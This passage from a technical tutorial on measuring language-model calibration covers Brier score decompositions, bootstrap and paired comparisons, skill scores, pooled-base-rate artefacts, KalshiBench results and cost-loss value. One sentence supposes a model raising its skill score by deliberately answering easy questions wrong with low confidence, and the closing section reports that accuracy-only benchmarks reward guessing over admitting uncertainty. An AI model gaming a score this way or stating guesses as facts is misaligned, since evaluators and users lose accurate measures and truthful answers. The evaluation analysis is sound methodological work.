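The bootstrap is one way to show this imprecision. The tester draws questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original, then recalculates the score. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results form an interval. This works well for Brier scores but less well for reliability terms near zero, as Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*. They asked models for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true,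 given the results of related experiments. Exactly half the hypotheses were true, so always stating 50% had a calibration error of exactly 0 on their main measure. Yet the bootstrap interval ran from 0.003 to 0.019, which excludes 0. Each draw adds chance variation, and because the measure cannot be negative, variation in either direction appears as error.

Such intervals can still separate large errors from small ones. On 2,000 of the hypotheses, which concerned the effects of drugs on genes, Claude Opus 5 had a reliability term of 0.114, with an interval from 0.102 to 0.129. A smaller model that Igoe and colleagues had trained for the task had a reliability term of 0.0007, no higher than a perfectly calibrated model would have on average with ten evenly spread groups.

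### The two within-bin terms

Putting similar probabilities in one bin reduces the number of groups and therefore the bias, but the three terms no longer add up to the Brier score, as the previous section showed. This is because the mean squared error in a bin equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. Each error is a stated probability minus an outcome, so its variance has three parts: the variance of the outcomes, the variance of the stated probabilities, and minus twice the covariance between them. Murphy's formula includes only the variance of the outcomes, because the other two parts are zero when all the questions in a group have the same stated probability.

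Write pₖⱼ for the probability stated for answer j in bin k, yₖⱼ for its outcome, and p̄ₖ for the average stated probability in the bin. The two terms that Stephenson and colleagues add are then

V = (1/N) Σ (pₖⱼ − p̄ₖ)²
C = (1/N) Σ (pₖⱼ − p̄ₖ)(yₖⱼ − qₖ)

with the sums running over all answers. Including both terms in resolution gives a "generalized resolution", equal to resolution − V + 2C, which depends less on the width of the bins. When all of model B's answers go into one bin, the ordinary resolution falls from 0.09 to 0, but the generalized resolution is still 0.084.

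The difference between the two versions is also the amount by which the Brier score gets worse if users see only the average for each bin. This matters for weather services that publish rounded forecasts. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of a European seasonal forecasting system that sorted its temperature probabilities into seven categories of unequal width.

These corrections can be as large as the quantity being estimated. For verbal confidence, the three terms from Ghosh and colleagues add up to 0.1724, compared with a Brier score of 0.1713. The gap of 0.0011 is more than half of the reliability term, which is 0.0017. Siegert's method of subtracting scores would give a reliability term of about 0.0006.

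ECE also depends on the number of bins. With 15 bins, the classifier in the same study had an ECE of 0.050, clearly worse than the 0.037 for verbal confidence. With ten bins, the two were nearly equal, at 0.034 and 0.033. Testers should therefore choose the bins before seeing the results and report how many they used. An R function from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) returns the standard, within-bin and bias-corrected terms together, so testers don't need to program the corrections themselves.

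### Isotonic regression instead of bins

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, let the data determine the groups. They use isotonic regression and assume only that a higher stated probability should not mean a lower chance of the event. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Sort the answers by stated probability and treat each as its own group, with a frequency of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
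2. If a group has a higher frequency than the next group up, merge the two and take their combined frequency.
3. Repeat until the frequencies never fall.

Suppose a model gives six answers with confidences of 20, 40, 50, 60, 80 and 90%, and the second, fifth and sixth are right. The initial frequencies are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The second frequency is higher than the third, so those two answers merge and share a frequency of 1/2. That is still higher than the fourth frequency, which is 0, so all three answers merge and share a frequency of 1/3. The recalibrated probabilities are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1.

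The three terms are then found by subtracting scores, following Siegert's method. The original confidences score 0.177, the recalibrated ones 0.111, and the base rate 0.25. Miscalibration, which corresponds to reliability, is 0.177 − 0.111 = 0.066. Discrimination, which corresponds to resolution, is 0.25 − 0.111 = 0.139, and uncertainty is 0.25. Miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty always equals the original score exactly, and neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative. If each stated probability has its own group and the observed frequencies rise with the stated probabilities, as for model B, the results are the same as Murphy's.

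The two methods differ when higher confidence goes with lower accuracy. When model B swapped its two confidences in the earlier example, Murphy's resolution stayed at 0.09. Isotonic regression merges the two groups, so discrimination falls to 0 and the whole loss counts as miscalibration. This result makes more sense for a user who takes higher confidence to mean a safer answer.

Isotonic regression does not remove the sampling bias, because it is fitted and scored on the same answers. The six answers above, with a recalibrated score of 0.111, are far too few to show that recalibration would help on new questions.

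Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend three plots to go with these components:

- **Reliability curve.** This is a reliability diagram drawn from the recalibrated probabilities, with a band that contains 90% of the curves a calibrated forecaster would produce by chance. Only parts of the curve well outside the band suggest real miscalibration.
- **ROC curve.** For every possible cut-off in confidence, this shows the share of right answers above the cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it. The area under the curve is the AUROC.
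- **Murphy curve.** This shows the average loss at every threshold a user might set for acting on an answer, and the area under it is the Brier score.

A similar simulation can test whether a reliability term differs from zero. The tester keeps the model's stated probabilities, draws random outcomes with those probabilities, and recalculates the term, repeating the draw and calculation a few thousand times. If the observed value is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, chance is unlikely to explain it.

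The example uses four institutions' day-ahead forecasts of solar flares of class C1.0 or stronger in 2016 and 2017. The uncertainty term was 0.211 for all four.

| Source of the forecasts | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 |
| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 |
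| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 |

The Dublin forecasts had the worst Brier score, but they distinguished days with flares from days without them much better than the Korean forecasts did. If both were recalibrated, the Dublin forecasts would score about 0.159 and the Korean ones about 0.177, though both figures are slightly optimistic. For a larger group, such as the 15 models in ConfidenceBench, Dimitriadis and colleagues suggest a single chart that plots discrimination against miscalibration, with parallel lines joining points of equal score.

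### Comparing two models

To find out whether model A really has a better Brier score than model B, a tester can do the following:

1. Give both models the same questions, and keep those for which both gave a usable probability.
2. For each question, subtract model B's squared error from model A's.
3. Average these differences. A negative average means that model A did better.
4. Bootstrap the questions, keeping both models' results for a question together, and take the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

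If the interval excludes zero, the difference is probably not due to chance, though in an own-answer test it still partly reflects accuracy.

Li and colleagues used this procedure for their prediction-market questions, with 10,000 bootstrap draws. On the more recent half of the questions, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.183, with an interval from 0.173 to 0.193. The newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.192, with an interval from 0.181 to 0.203. The paired difference was 0.009 in favor of the older model, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.017. Because this interval excludes zero, the test can separate the models even though their individual intervals overlap.

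Pairing narrows the interval because a question that surprises one model tends to surprise the other. The variance of a difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

and a high covariance makes it small. Across pairs of Claude models, the squared errors on the recent questions had an average correlation of 0.75. If both models' errors vary equally, this reduces the variance of the difference to a quarter of what it would be with separate sets of questions. For the two Opus models, getting an equally narrow interval without pairing would take more than three times as many questions.

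The Opus result is still weak evidence that the newer model is worse, because it was one of five comparisons and its interval only just excluded zero. The other significant result, the larger Qwen2.5 model's lead of 0.024 over the smaller, was much clearer, with an interval from 0.014 to 0.035. The remaining three intervals, all for pairs of Claude models, included zero.

Li and colleagues compared two models only on questions that both had answered, which left 1,152 of about 1,500 for comparisons with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They chose not to fill the gaps with a value such as 50%, because models fail to give a usable probability on different kinds of question, and any filler would bias the comparison. However, the comparison doesn't measure how the models perform on the missing questions.

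Pairing cannot help when the questions differ. Li and colleagues also report that Claude Opus had a lower reliability term on the recent questions (0.012, interval 0.007 to 0.021) than on the older ones (0.023, interval 0.016 to 0.034), and they describe this as better calibration. The intervals overlap, so the evidence for an improvement is modest.

These results give a rough idea of how many questions a comparison needs. With 1,501 questions, the interval for the two Opus models extended 0.008 to either side. The width of the interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so in a similar comparison with 200 questions it would extend about 0.022 to either side. By that estimate, the top five entries in ConfidenceBench, which scored between 0.103 and 0.121, could all be tied.

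### Related questions and long answers

The bootstrap described above treats each question as independent. The 4,928 Pacific forecasts that Stephenson and colleagues analyzed come from 56 neighboring places on 88 dates, and when one part of the ocean is warm, the next part usually is too. Resampling individual forecasts would therefore make the results look more certain than they are, whereas resampling whole dates would keep related forecasts together.

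For a language model, the unit to resample might be a whole long answer, as in the earlier discussion of biographies, or a question with all its repeated answers. Igoe and colleagues showed models up to 16 experimental results for each hypothesis, one at a time, and recorded how each result changed the stated probability. They calculated intervals for these changes by resampling whole hypotheses. When they compared models directly, they used the same resample for every model, which combines this method with pairing.

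How to resample topics depends on what the test is meant to show. Igoe and colleagues had three fields of biology and resampled within each, so every field always had the same weight. Their intervals therefore apply to new hypotheses in those three fields. A tester who wants conclusions about other topics should resample whole topics, which requires many more than three.

Mixing topics also affects the terms. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, note that the usual decomposition suits repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain. In a tournament with hundreds of different political questions, "option A" means something different each time, so its base rate is arbitrary. Merkle and Hartman therefore average the terms over different ways of labeling the options.

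The wording of true-or-false statements can also affect the terms. A test could include "Finley began in 1886", which is false, or "Finley did not begin in 1886", which is true. A model that gives the first 15% and the second 85% has the same squared error either way, but the choice changes the base rate, and therefore the uncertainty term and often the resolution. Comparing these terms across models requires using the same wording for every model.

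Merkle and Hartman also keep questions with many forecasts from counting too much. Forecasters in their tournament, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored, updated their probabilities every day, so a question open for months produced far more forecasts than one that closed in a week. The organizers averaged the daily scores for each question before averaging across questions. To split such a score into the three terms, Merkle and Hartman give each forecast a weight, replace each group's share of the forecasts with the sum of its weights, and use weighted frequencies.

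The same method works for long answers. Suppose a model writes one biography with 10 claims, 9 of them right, and another with 40 claims, 20 of them right. Its accuracy is 58% if every claim counts equally and 70% if every biography does. Before calculating the base rate, the tester should choose between these figures based on whether they want to describe a typical claim or a typical biography.

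## Measuring skill against a base rate

A Brier score of 0.18 is good on some sets of questions and bad on others, so weather forecasters often report how much a forecast improves on a simple reference forecast. The Brier skill score is

skill = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast / Brier score of the reference)

It is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts that only equal the reference, and negative for worse ones, with no fixed lower limit.

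The most common reference states the base rate every time. If the base rate comes from the same answers that the tester is scoring, the reference score is the uncertainty term, and Murphy's decomposition gives

skill = 1 − (reliability − resolution + uncertainty) / uncertainty
= (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty

For the overconfident model B, which got 60 of 100 questions right, the skill is (0.09 − 0.02125) / 0.24 = 0.29. Model A, which gave a probability of 60% every time, has a skill of 0. Finley's tornado forecasts have a skill of −0.90 as he issued them and 0.14 with Köppen's frequencies.

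The classifier that Xi and colleagues trained for Qwen3-14B had a skill of −0.25 on SimpleQA and 0.28 on NQ-open, although its Brier score was lower on SimpleQA.

### What climatology means for a fact

For rain, climatology is how often it has rained at that place and time of year. A single fact has no such frequency, since Finley either began in 1884 or did not. The model's success on similar questions does have a frequency, but the tester has to decide which questions are similar. There are several possible references:

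| Reference | What it states for each answer | What a model needs to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% for a random guess among four options | Knowledge of some of the answers |
| Overall accuracy | The share of all the model's answers that are correct | Some ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones |
| Accuracy by group | The share correct on the same topic, or for equally well-known subjects | The same ability within a group |
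| Question-only classifier | A probability calculated from the wording of the question | Information that the wording does not contain |
| Another model | The probability that an older or different model gives | Better forecasts than that model's |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues use chance, which scores 0.1875 on their four-option questions. Against this reference, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 both have a skill of 0.45, and the human volunteer has 0.44. With each one's own accuracy as the reference, the volunteer leads with 0.50, followed by Claude with 0.44 and Gemini with 0.28. The chance reference gives Gemini credit for knowing more answers, while the other measures only how well it judged the answers it gave.

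Random guessing can't serve as the reference for open-ended questions. A random guess at a chemist's birthplace is almost never right, so a guesser who always stated 0% confidence would score almost perfectly.

Readers also need to check what kind of forecast would score 0 on a published skill score. *FutureSim* (2026) reports a "Brier skill score" equal to 1 minus the sum of the squared errors, so an agent that names no outcome scores 0. A forecast that gives the winning team a 55% chance and two losing teams 25% and 10% scores 0.725. That is better than abstaining, but the score doesn't show whether the forecast is better than a base rate.

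Overall accuracy is an easy base rate to calculate, but a model can beat it just by being less confident about chemistry than about geography. Using accuracy by topic removes that advantage but makes the samples smaller. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measured how well 33 models' confidence separated right from wrong answers in each subject area of MMLU. The models' overall ranking was similar on half the questions, with a correlation of 0.87. Each model's pattern of strong and weak subjects was much less stable, so a tester who reports skill by topic needs many wrong answers in each topic.

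Evaluators can also group questions by how well known the subject is. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) did this for Llama 3 8B, using monthly Wikipedia page views. Errors unconnected with what the model had learned about the subject made up 94% of the sample for the least popular subjects and 34% for the most popular. But the model also made errors based on real associations with a subject, mainly for popular subjects, where page views often could not distinguish these errors from correct answers.

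A subject's popularity also affects models differently. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4's share of correct output fell from 69% for obscure subjects to 62% for popular ones, while DeepSeek V3.2's rose from 37% to 48%. A tester who sets the base rate by popularity therefore has to estimate it separately for each model.

### Predicting correctness from the question alone

A classifier given only the question can combine topic, popularity and wording into one reference forecast. If it predicts whether a language model will answer correctly about as well as the model's own confidence does, that confidence may reflect only the type of question.

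Ghosh and colleagues compared a classifier that read a model's internal state with a program that only counted the question's words, giving rare words more weight. In 9 of 11 combinations of model and factual dataset, the word counts predicted disagreement among a model's sampled answers at least as well as the classifier did at its earliest informative layer. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on popular subjects, for example, the word counts had an AUROC of 0.882 and the classifier had 0.864. Part of the models' apparent self-knowledge may therefore come from a base rate for each type of question.

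The internal classifier, at its best layer, outperformed the other program in all 11 comparisons, by 0.04 to 0.13. Choosing the best of 21 layers after seeing the results favors the classifier, but its consistent lead suggests that later layers contain information beyond the wording. Both programs predicted disagreement rather than correctness, so the experiment doesn't show how well either would detect wrong answers.

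In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) used a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, too small to know many facts, to predict which questions Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. Its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets. The encoder could do this partly because models are better at some subjects than others, and because a guess on a two-choice question is right half the time.

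The question-only encoder's highest AUROC, 0.83, was on the ParaRel dataset. It fell to 0.58 when the training and test questions came from different subject areas. A classifier using Llama's internal states also fell, from 0.89 to 0.70, but its lead over the encoder grew from 0.06 to 0.13. The internal states therefore did contain extra information, though much less than the 0.89 alone would suggest.

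A skill score can also compare a forecasting system with a competitor instead of climatology (Wheatcroft, 2019, *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*). The comparison is simple when both models forecast the same events. On the recent prediction-market questions that Li and colleagues used, Claude Opus 4.6 had a skill of 0.11 against the base rate but −0.05 against the older Opus 4.1.

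When two models each forecast whether their own answers are correct, they are forecasting different events. To compare them, the reference model has to predict whether the other model's answers are correct. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned two models to predict whether answers to MMLU questions were correct. Qwen2.5-72B did this better for Llama3-70B's answers than Llama3-70B did.

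Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such results can hide real self-knowledge. In their tests, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a signal that predicts one model's success also predicts the other's. They therefore looked at questions that only one of the two models got right. On these questions, a classifier using a model's own internal states predicted its success better than classifiers using another model's, in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The advantage closed only about 5% of the gap to a perfect AUROC, and it did not appear in mathematics. The three models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may differ.

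### The two islands

Hamill and Juras (2006) show in *Measuring forecast skill* how a pooled skill score can be high even when the forecasts have no skill. They imagine a planet covered by ocean except for two small, isolated islands. The weather on each island varies randomly from day to day, so the best possible forecast is that island's climatology.

Hamill and Juras simulated daily maximum temperatures on two islands. The temperatures follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of α on one island and −α on the other. The event is a temperature above zero. Each day's forecast probability is the share of 100 random draws from the island's own distribution that are above zero. The draws contain no information about that day's weather. The simulation covered 40,000 days on each island for each value of α.

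Skill should be zero for every α, but the pooled skill score rises as α increases and the islands' climates become more different. The usual calculation combines the days from both islands and uses the event's overall frequency, 50%, as the reference. At α = 1, the event happens on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one, and the skill score is about 0.46. At α = 1.28, the frequencies are 90% and 10%, and the score is about 0.64. The forecasts get credit only for differing between the islands, which requires no more than knowing each island's climate.

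The same thing can happen with a language model. Suppose half the questions in a test ask for capital cities, which the model gets right 90% of the time, and half ask for the birthplaces of obscure chemists, which it gets right 10% of the time. Suppose it also gives a confidence of exactly 90% for every capital and 10% for every birthplace.

| Questions | Base rate | Model's Brier score | Reference score | Skill |
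|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 90% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Birthplaces | 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| All together | 50% | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

Whether the 0.64 is real skill depends on what the user already knows. The islanders know which island they live on, and many users would guess that a chatbot is better at capitals than at obscure chemists. The warning would help a user who could not have guessed that, but neither kind of user can tell which capitals the model got wrong.

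AUROC has the same problem. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give an example of two questions with ten responses each. Nine responses to the first question are right, and all ten get a confidence score of 1. One response to the second question is right, and all ten get a score of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 when the responses are pooled but 0.5 for each question separately.

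Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula that explains the difference:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUROC between questions

Here λ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both responses answer the same question. The example from Zhou and colleagues has 100 pairs of one right and one wrong response. Both responses answer the same question in 18 pairs, so λ is 0.18 and those pairs are all ties, each counted as half. The right response has the higher score in 81 of the other 82 pairs. The pooled value is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × (81/82) = 0.9.

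If a test has only one answer per question, λ is 0. Such a test can show whether confidence separates easy questions from hard ones, but not whether it separates good attempts from bad attempts at the same question. Bulut reconstructed an earlier classifier that predicted, from the start of a model's reasoning, whether the model would solve a mathematics problem. The classifier's AUROC was 0.849 when pooled across problems, but 0.496 within problems, which is no better than chance.

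Results for other reasoning models are less extreme. Zhou and colleagues used token probabilities to measure how certain five models were when answering mathematics and science questions. For every model and measure of certainty, certainty was better at identifying which questions a model was likely to get right than which of its answers to the same question were right. Among answers to the same question, certainty was close to chance at identifying the right ones for one model but comparatively informative for another.

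Mixing groups can change which method looks better. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) reanalyzed scores for a 12-billion-parameter model on four datasets. It found pairs of confidence methods in which one did better on every dataset but worse on some mixtures of them. The pattern also held in a separate part of the data not used to find the pairs. For a similar reason, *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) relies on the average AUROC across its separate sets of questions instead of the pooled AUROC.

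Recalibration can also create this effect. When Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated verbal confidence and classifier scores separately for each combination of model and dataset, the pooled correlation between the two rose from 0.09 to 0.83. They attribute most of the 0.83 to differences in difficulty between the combinations.

### Correcting for different base rates

Hamill and Juras recommend analyzing each group separately if there are enough data. For a tester who needs a single number, they propose two calculations. Suppose group k has nₖ of the N answers, a base rate of ōₖ and a Brier score of Bₖ. If the base rates come from the test itself, the reference score for the group is

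Rₖ = ōₖ(1 − ōₖ)

One solution is to average the reference scores first and then calculate skill once:

skill = 1 − B / Σ (nₖ/N) Rₖ

where B is the Brier score for the whole test. The other is to calculate skill in each group and then average:

skill = Σ (nₖ/N) (1 − Bₖ/Rₖ)

Both formulas give zero for the islands and for the capitals and birthplaces, but they can differ when some groups are more uncertain than others. Suppose a model gets 95% of capitals right and always states 95%, so it has no skill on them. It gets half of the birthplaces right, and its Brier score on those is 0.15, compared with 0.25 for the reference. With equal numbers of each, the results are:

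| Calculation | Reference score | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| One base rate for all questions | 0.199 | 0.50 |
| Averaged reference scores | 0.149 | 0.34 |
| Averaged skill scores | 0.0475 and 0.25 | 0.20 |

Only the last figure, halfway between 0 and 0.4, gives the two topics equal weight. Averaging the reference scores still gives the birthplaces more weight, because they contribute most of the uncertainty. Hamill and Juras demonstrate this with another pair of islands. Forecasts are useless on one island and closely correlated with the weather on the other. As temperatures on the second island become more variable, the event occurs there more often, rising from about 3% of days to 26%, and the combined score moves toward that island's score.

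Averaging skill scores has a weakness, which is that dividing by a small Rₖ can give an extreme result. If a model gets 99 of 100 easy questions right but states 90% confidence each time, its Brier score is only 0.018. The reference scores 0.0099, so skill on that topic is −0.82. If the model gets every question right, Rₖ is 0 and skill is undefined.

If the tester calculates base rates from the same answers being scored, a small group's base rate fits those answers too closely, which makes the reference look too good and the model's skill too low. It is better to estimate base rates from other questions of the same kind. The tester could also choose an event that is equally frequent in every group, such as a temperature above the local median. For language models, the tester could use a set of fixed claims with equal numbers of true and false statements on each topic.

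Hamill and Juras scored 25 years of winter rain forecasts for the United States with a skill measure for yes-or-no forecasts. The pooled score was about 0.415, but grouping places by how often they had heavy rain lowered it to about 0.28. They also suggest checking that climatological forecasts score zero skill. A tester can run the same check on a language model by replacing each stated confidence with the model's accuracy on the question's topic.

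### Models with different accuracies

The reference score depends on accuracy, so skill scores for different models have different denominators. A model that gets 60% of its answers right has a reference score of 0.24, and one that gets 95% right has a reference score of 0.0475. Suppose each model always gives a confidence 10 percentage points below its accuracy, which is 50% for the first and 85% for the second. Both have a reliability term of 0.01 and no resolution, but their skill scores are −0.04 and −0.21 because the second model's error is divided by a reference score about one-fifth as large.

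The more accurate model also has less room to improve. Lowering its Brier score by 0.02 would raise its skill score by 0.42, while the same change would raise the other model's by only 0.08. For this reason, Xi and colleagues treat the uncertainty term as comparable only within one model and dataset. A model could also raise its skill score by deliberately getting some easy questions wrong and giving those answers low confidence.

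Wheatcroft argues for reporting plain differences between scores instead of skill scores. One of his reasons is that skill scores are biased in small samples. If two forecasting systems for a quantity such as temperature have independent, normally distributed errors of the same average size, the expected skill of one against the other over N forecasts is

1 − N/(N − 2) = −2/(N − 2)

This is −0.11 for 20 forecasts and −0.01 for 200, even though the systems are equally good. In his simulations, Brier skill scores were also biased, but the difference between two Brier scores was not.

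He also objects that a skill of 1 is usually impossible, because small errors in measuring today's weather limit how accurate any forecast can be. This objection is weaker for established facts, which somebody already knows. But using plain differences from the reference score doesn't solve the problem of different events, because a difference of 0.02 is still harder to achieve when the reference score is only 0.0475. To compare models fairly, the tester needs to use the same events for all of them.

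### KalshiBench

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested models on KalshiBench, a set of 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. All the questions settled after 1 October 2025, so the models could not have learned the outcomes in training. The answer was "yes" for 40% of them, which gives a reference score of about 0.24 for every model. The models had to give an answer and the probability, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes".

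| Model | Brier score | Skill | "No" answers | Probabilities below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.227 | 0.057 | 191 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.339 | −0.407 | 204 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.346 | −0.437 | 228 | 117 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.347 | −0.446 | 211 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 0.433 | −0.799 | 231 | 1 |

Nel concludes that only Claude Opus 4.5 beat the base rate, and that extended reasoning seemed to make GPT-5.2 less well calibrated. The last two columns, which come from other tables in his paper, cast doubt on the negative scores. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a probability below 50% only once, probably because it stated its confidence in its own answer instead of the probability of "yes".

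GPT-5.2's answers with a stated confidence above 90% also support this explanation. They were right about 72% of the time, but the outcome was "yes" only about 34% of the time. If a stated 95% was confidence in "no", the test scored it as a 95% forecast of "yes". Under this reading, GPT-5.2 would still be overconfident, with an average confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 65%, but much less so than its skill of −0.799 suggests. The other three models with negative skill have the same mismatch to a lesser degree.

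Claude's numbers mostly agree with its answers, so its score is more credible. But its Brier score is only 0.014 better than the reference, a difference that could easily be due to chance on 300 questions.

Among categories with at least 20 questions, the share of "yes" outcomes ranged from 21% for elections to 60% for companies. A reference that forecasts each category's own base rate scores about 0.224 on average across all 13 categories, slightly better than Claude. But those base rates come from the same 300 questions. Splitting the questions by category lowered the reference score by 0.017, and about 0.010 of that would be expected on average even if the categories had no real differences. The data therefore can't show whether Claude knew more than the typical outcome for each category.

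### Why zero skill has no fixed meaning

Meteorologists call a score equitable if it gives every forecast without skill the same value, which could then serve as a universal zero. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that no additive score, meaning one that averages a separate penalty for each forecast, can be both equitable and strictly proper.

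Let S₁(p) be the penalty for stating p when the event happens, and S₀(p) the penalty when it does not. For the Brier score, these are (1 − p)² and p². A forecaster who believes the probability is q expects a penalty of

(1 − q)S₀(p) + qS₁(p)

If the score is proper, this is lowest at p = q, so its slope there is zero. Writing S₀′ and S₁′ for the slopes of the two penalties, and setting q = p, gives

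S₀′(p) / S₁′(p) = −p / (1 − p)

Now consider forecasters who always state the same p, whatever the question. They have no skill, so an equitable score must give them all the same average. If the base rate is ō, that average is

(1 − ō)S₀(p) + ōS₁(p)

For it to be the same at every p, its slope must be zero everywhere, so

S₀′(p) / S₁′(p) = −ō / (1 − ō)

The first condition requires the ratio to change with p and the second requires it to stay constant, so no score can meet both. Intuitively, under a strictly proper score, a forecaster who knows only the base rate must do best by stating it, so other constant forecasts must score worse.

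For a model that gets 60% of its answers right, four ways of stating confidence without any information about individual answers give different results:

| Stated confidence | Expected Brier score | Skill against the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | 0.24 | 0 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| Always 90% | 0.33 | −0.38 |
| A random number from 0 to 100% | 0.33 | −0.39 |

A model with a Brier score of 0.28 would therefore have negative skill against the base rate and positive skill against random confidence. Jolliffe and Stephenson think that propriety matters more than equitability, so testers should accept that the score counted as zero skill depends on the reference forecast. They suggest requiring a forecast to beat the best unskilled forecast, which for the Brier score is the base rate. Alternatively, testers can avoid the word "skill" and compare the scores of different systems.

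A model's confidence can be informative even when its skill is negative. The classifier that Alves and Vermeersch trained for Gemma 2 2B scored no better than the base rate at first, but had a skill of about 0.4 after recalibration. Nel's description of negative skill as "worse than uninformed guessing" is therefore true of the scores, but not necessarily of the information in the model's confidence.

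The proof doesn't cover the Brier skill score when its base rate comes from the test, because that score's denominator depends on all the outcomes, so the score is not additive. Jolliffe and Stephenson suspect that the same conflict exists there. The score is also not strictly proper in small samples. Suppose a forecaster believes that each of three independent events has a 30% chance. If all three have the same outcome, the reference score is 0 and skill is undefined. In the remaining cases, each event happens 43% of the time, so a forecaster who expects the tester to discard undefined results can expect a higher skill score by stating 43% instead of 30%. This incentive disappears as the number of questions grows, and using a base rate from separate data removes it even in a small test.

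## Scoring refusals and judging the value of confidence to a user

A forecast's value to users depends on what they can do with it and how serious their mistakes would be. Skill scores compare a forecast with a reference but don't measure this value. Meteorologists often study it with the cost-loss model, which describes a single decision and also suggests how to score a language model that declines to answer.

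### The cost-loss model

Suppose a road crew can grit a road at cost C, and suffers a loss L if ice forms on a road it hasn't gritted. If the probability of ice is q, gritting costs C and waiting costs qL on average, so the crew should grit when

q > C/L

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists cost-loss ratios from earlier studies, including 0.125 for winter road-gritting and 0.03 for drying raisins. With a ratio of 0.125, a crew should grit the roads when the chance of ice is above 12.5%, even if ice is unlikely.

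A yes-or-no forecast forces every user to act at the same probability threshold. Richardson examined five-day forecasts of rain from the European weather centre ECMWF. With the yes-or-no version, users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3 gained up to 40% of the savings possible with perfect forecasts, but users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users, because each could choose their own threshold.

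He measures value as

value = (E_base − E_forecast) / (E_base − E_perfect)

where E is the user's average expense. E_base is the cheaper of always acting and never acting, which a user can choose from the base rate alone. Perfect forecasts have a value of 1, and forecasts that save nothing have a value of 0. Forecasters still use this scale, for example in *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which tests six-hour forecasts of extreme rain.

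*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the same model to reviewing an answer before releasing it. A chatbot's user has a similar choice. Let C be the cost of checking an answer, L the loss from relying on a wrong one, and p the probability that the answer is right. Relying on it is cheaper when (1 − p)L < C, or

p > 1 − C/L

If checking takes five minutes and a mistake would waste an hour, the user should rely on answers with more than a 92% chance of being right.

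The overconfident model B from earlier sections shows how much the result depends on the user. It gave 95% confidence to 50 answers, of which 45 were right, and 50% to another 50, of which 15 were right. With L set to 1, and assuming that a check always prevents the loss, the average expense per answer is:

| Cost of checking | Without confidence | With stated confidence | With recalibrated confidence |
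|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.08 (check all) | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 (check all) | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 (check none) | 0.40 | 0.35 |

When checking an answer costs 0.20, the model's overconfidence does the user no harm, and the stated confidence has a value of 0.42. When checking costs 0.08, the value is −0.21, because the user trusts the answers marked 95% although one in ten is wrong. When checking costs 0.60, the user misses a saving by not checking the answers marked 50%, of which only 30% are correct.

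### Why accuracy rewards guessing

A model that declines to answer when it is unsure saves its user from some of these mistakes, but most tests don't reward it for this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this is one reason models keep stating falsehoods. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average and a refusal earns 0. Guessing therefore scores better on average than refusing, however unsure the model is.

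Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks featured on influential leaderboards and found only one that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. Developers use such scores to choose models and training methods, so the incentive can affect how models behave. (Three of the four researchers work or have worked for OpenAI.)

Their results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA illustrate the problem:

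| | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

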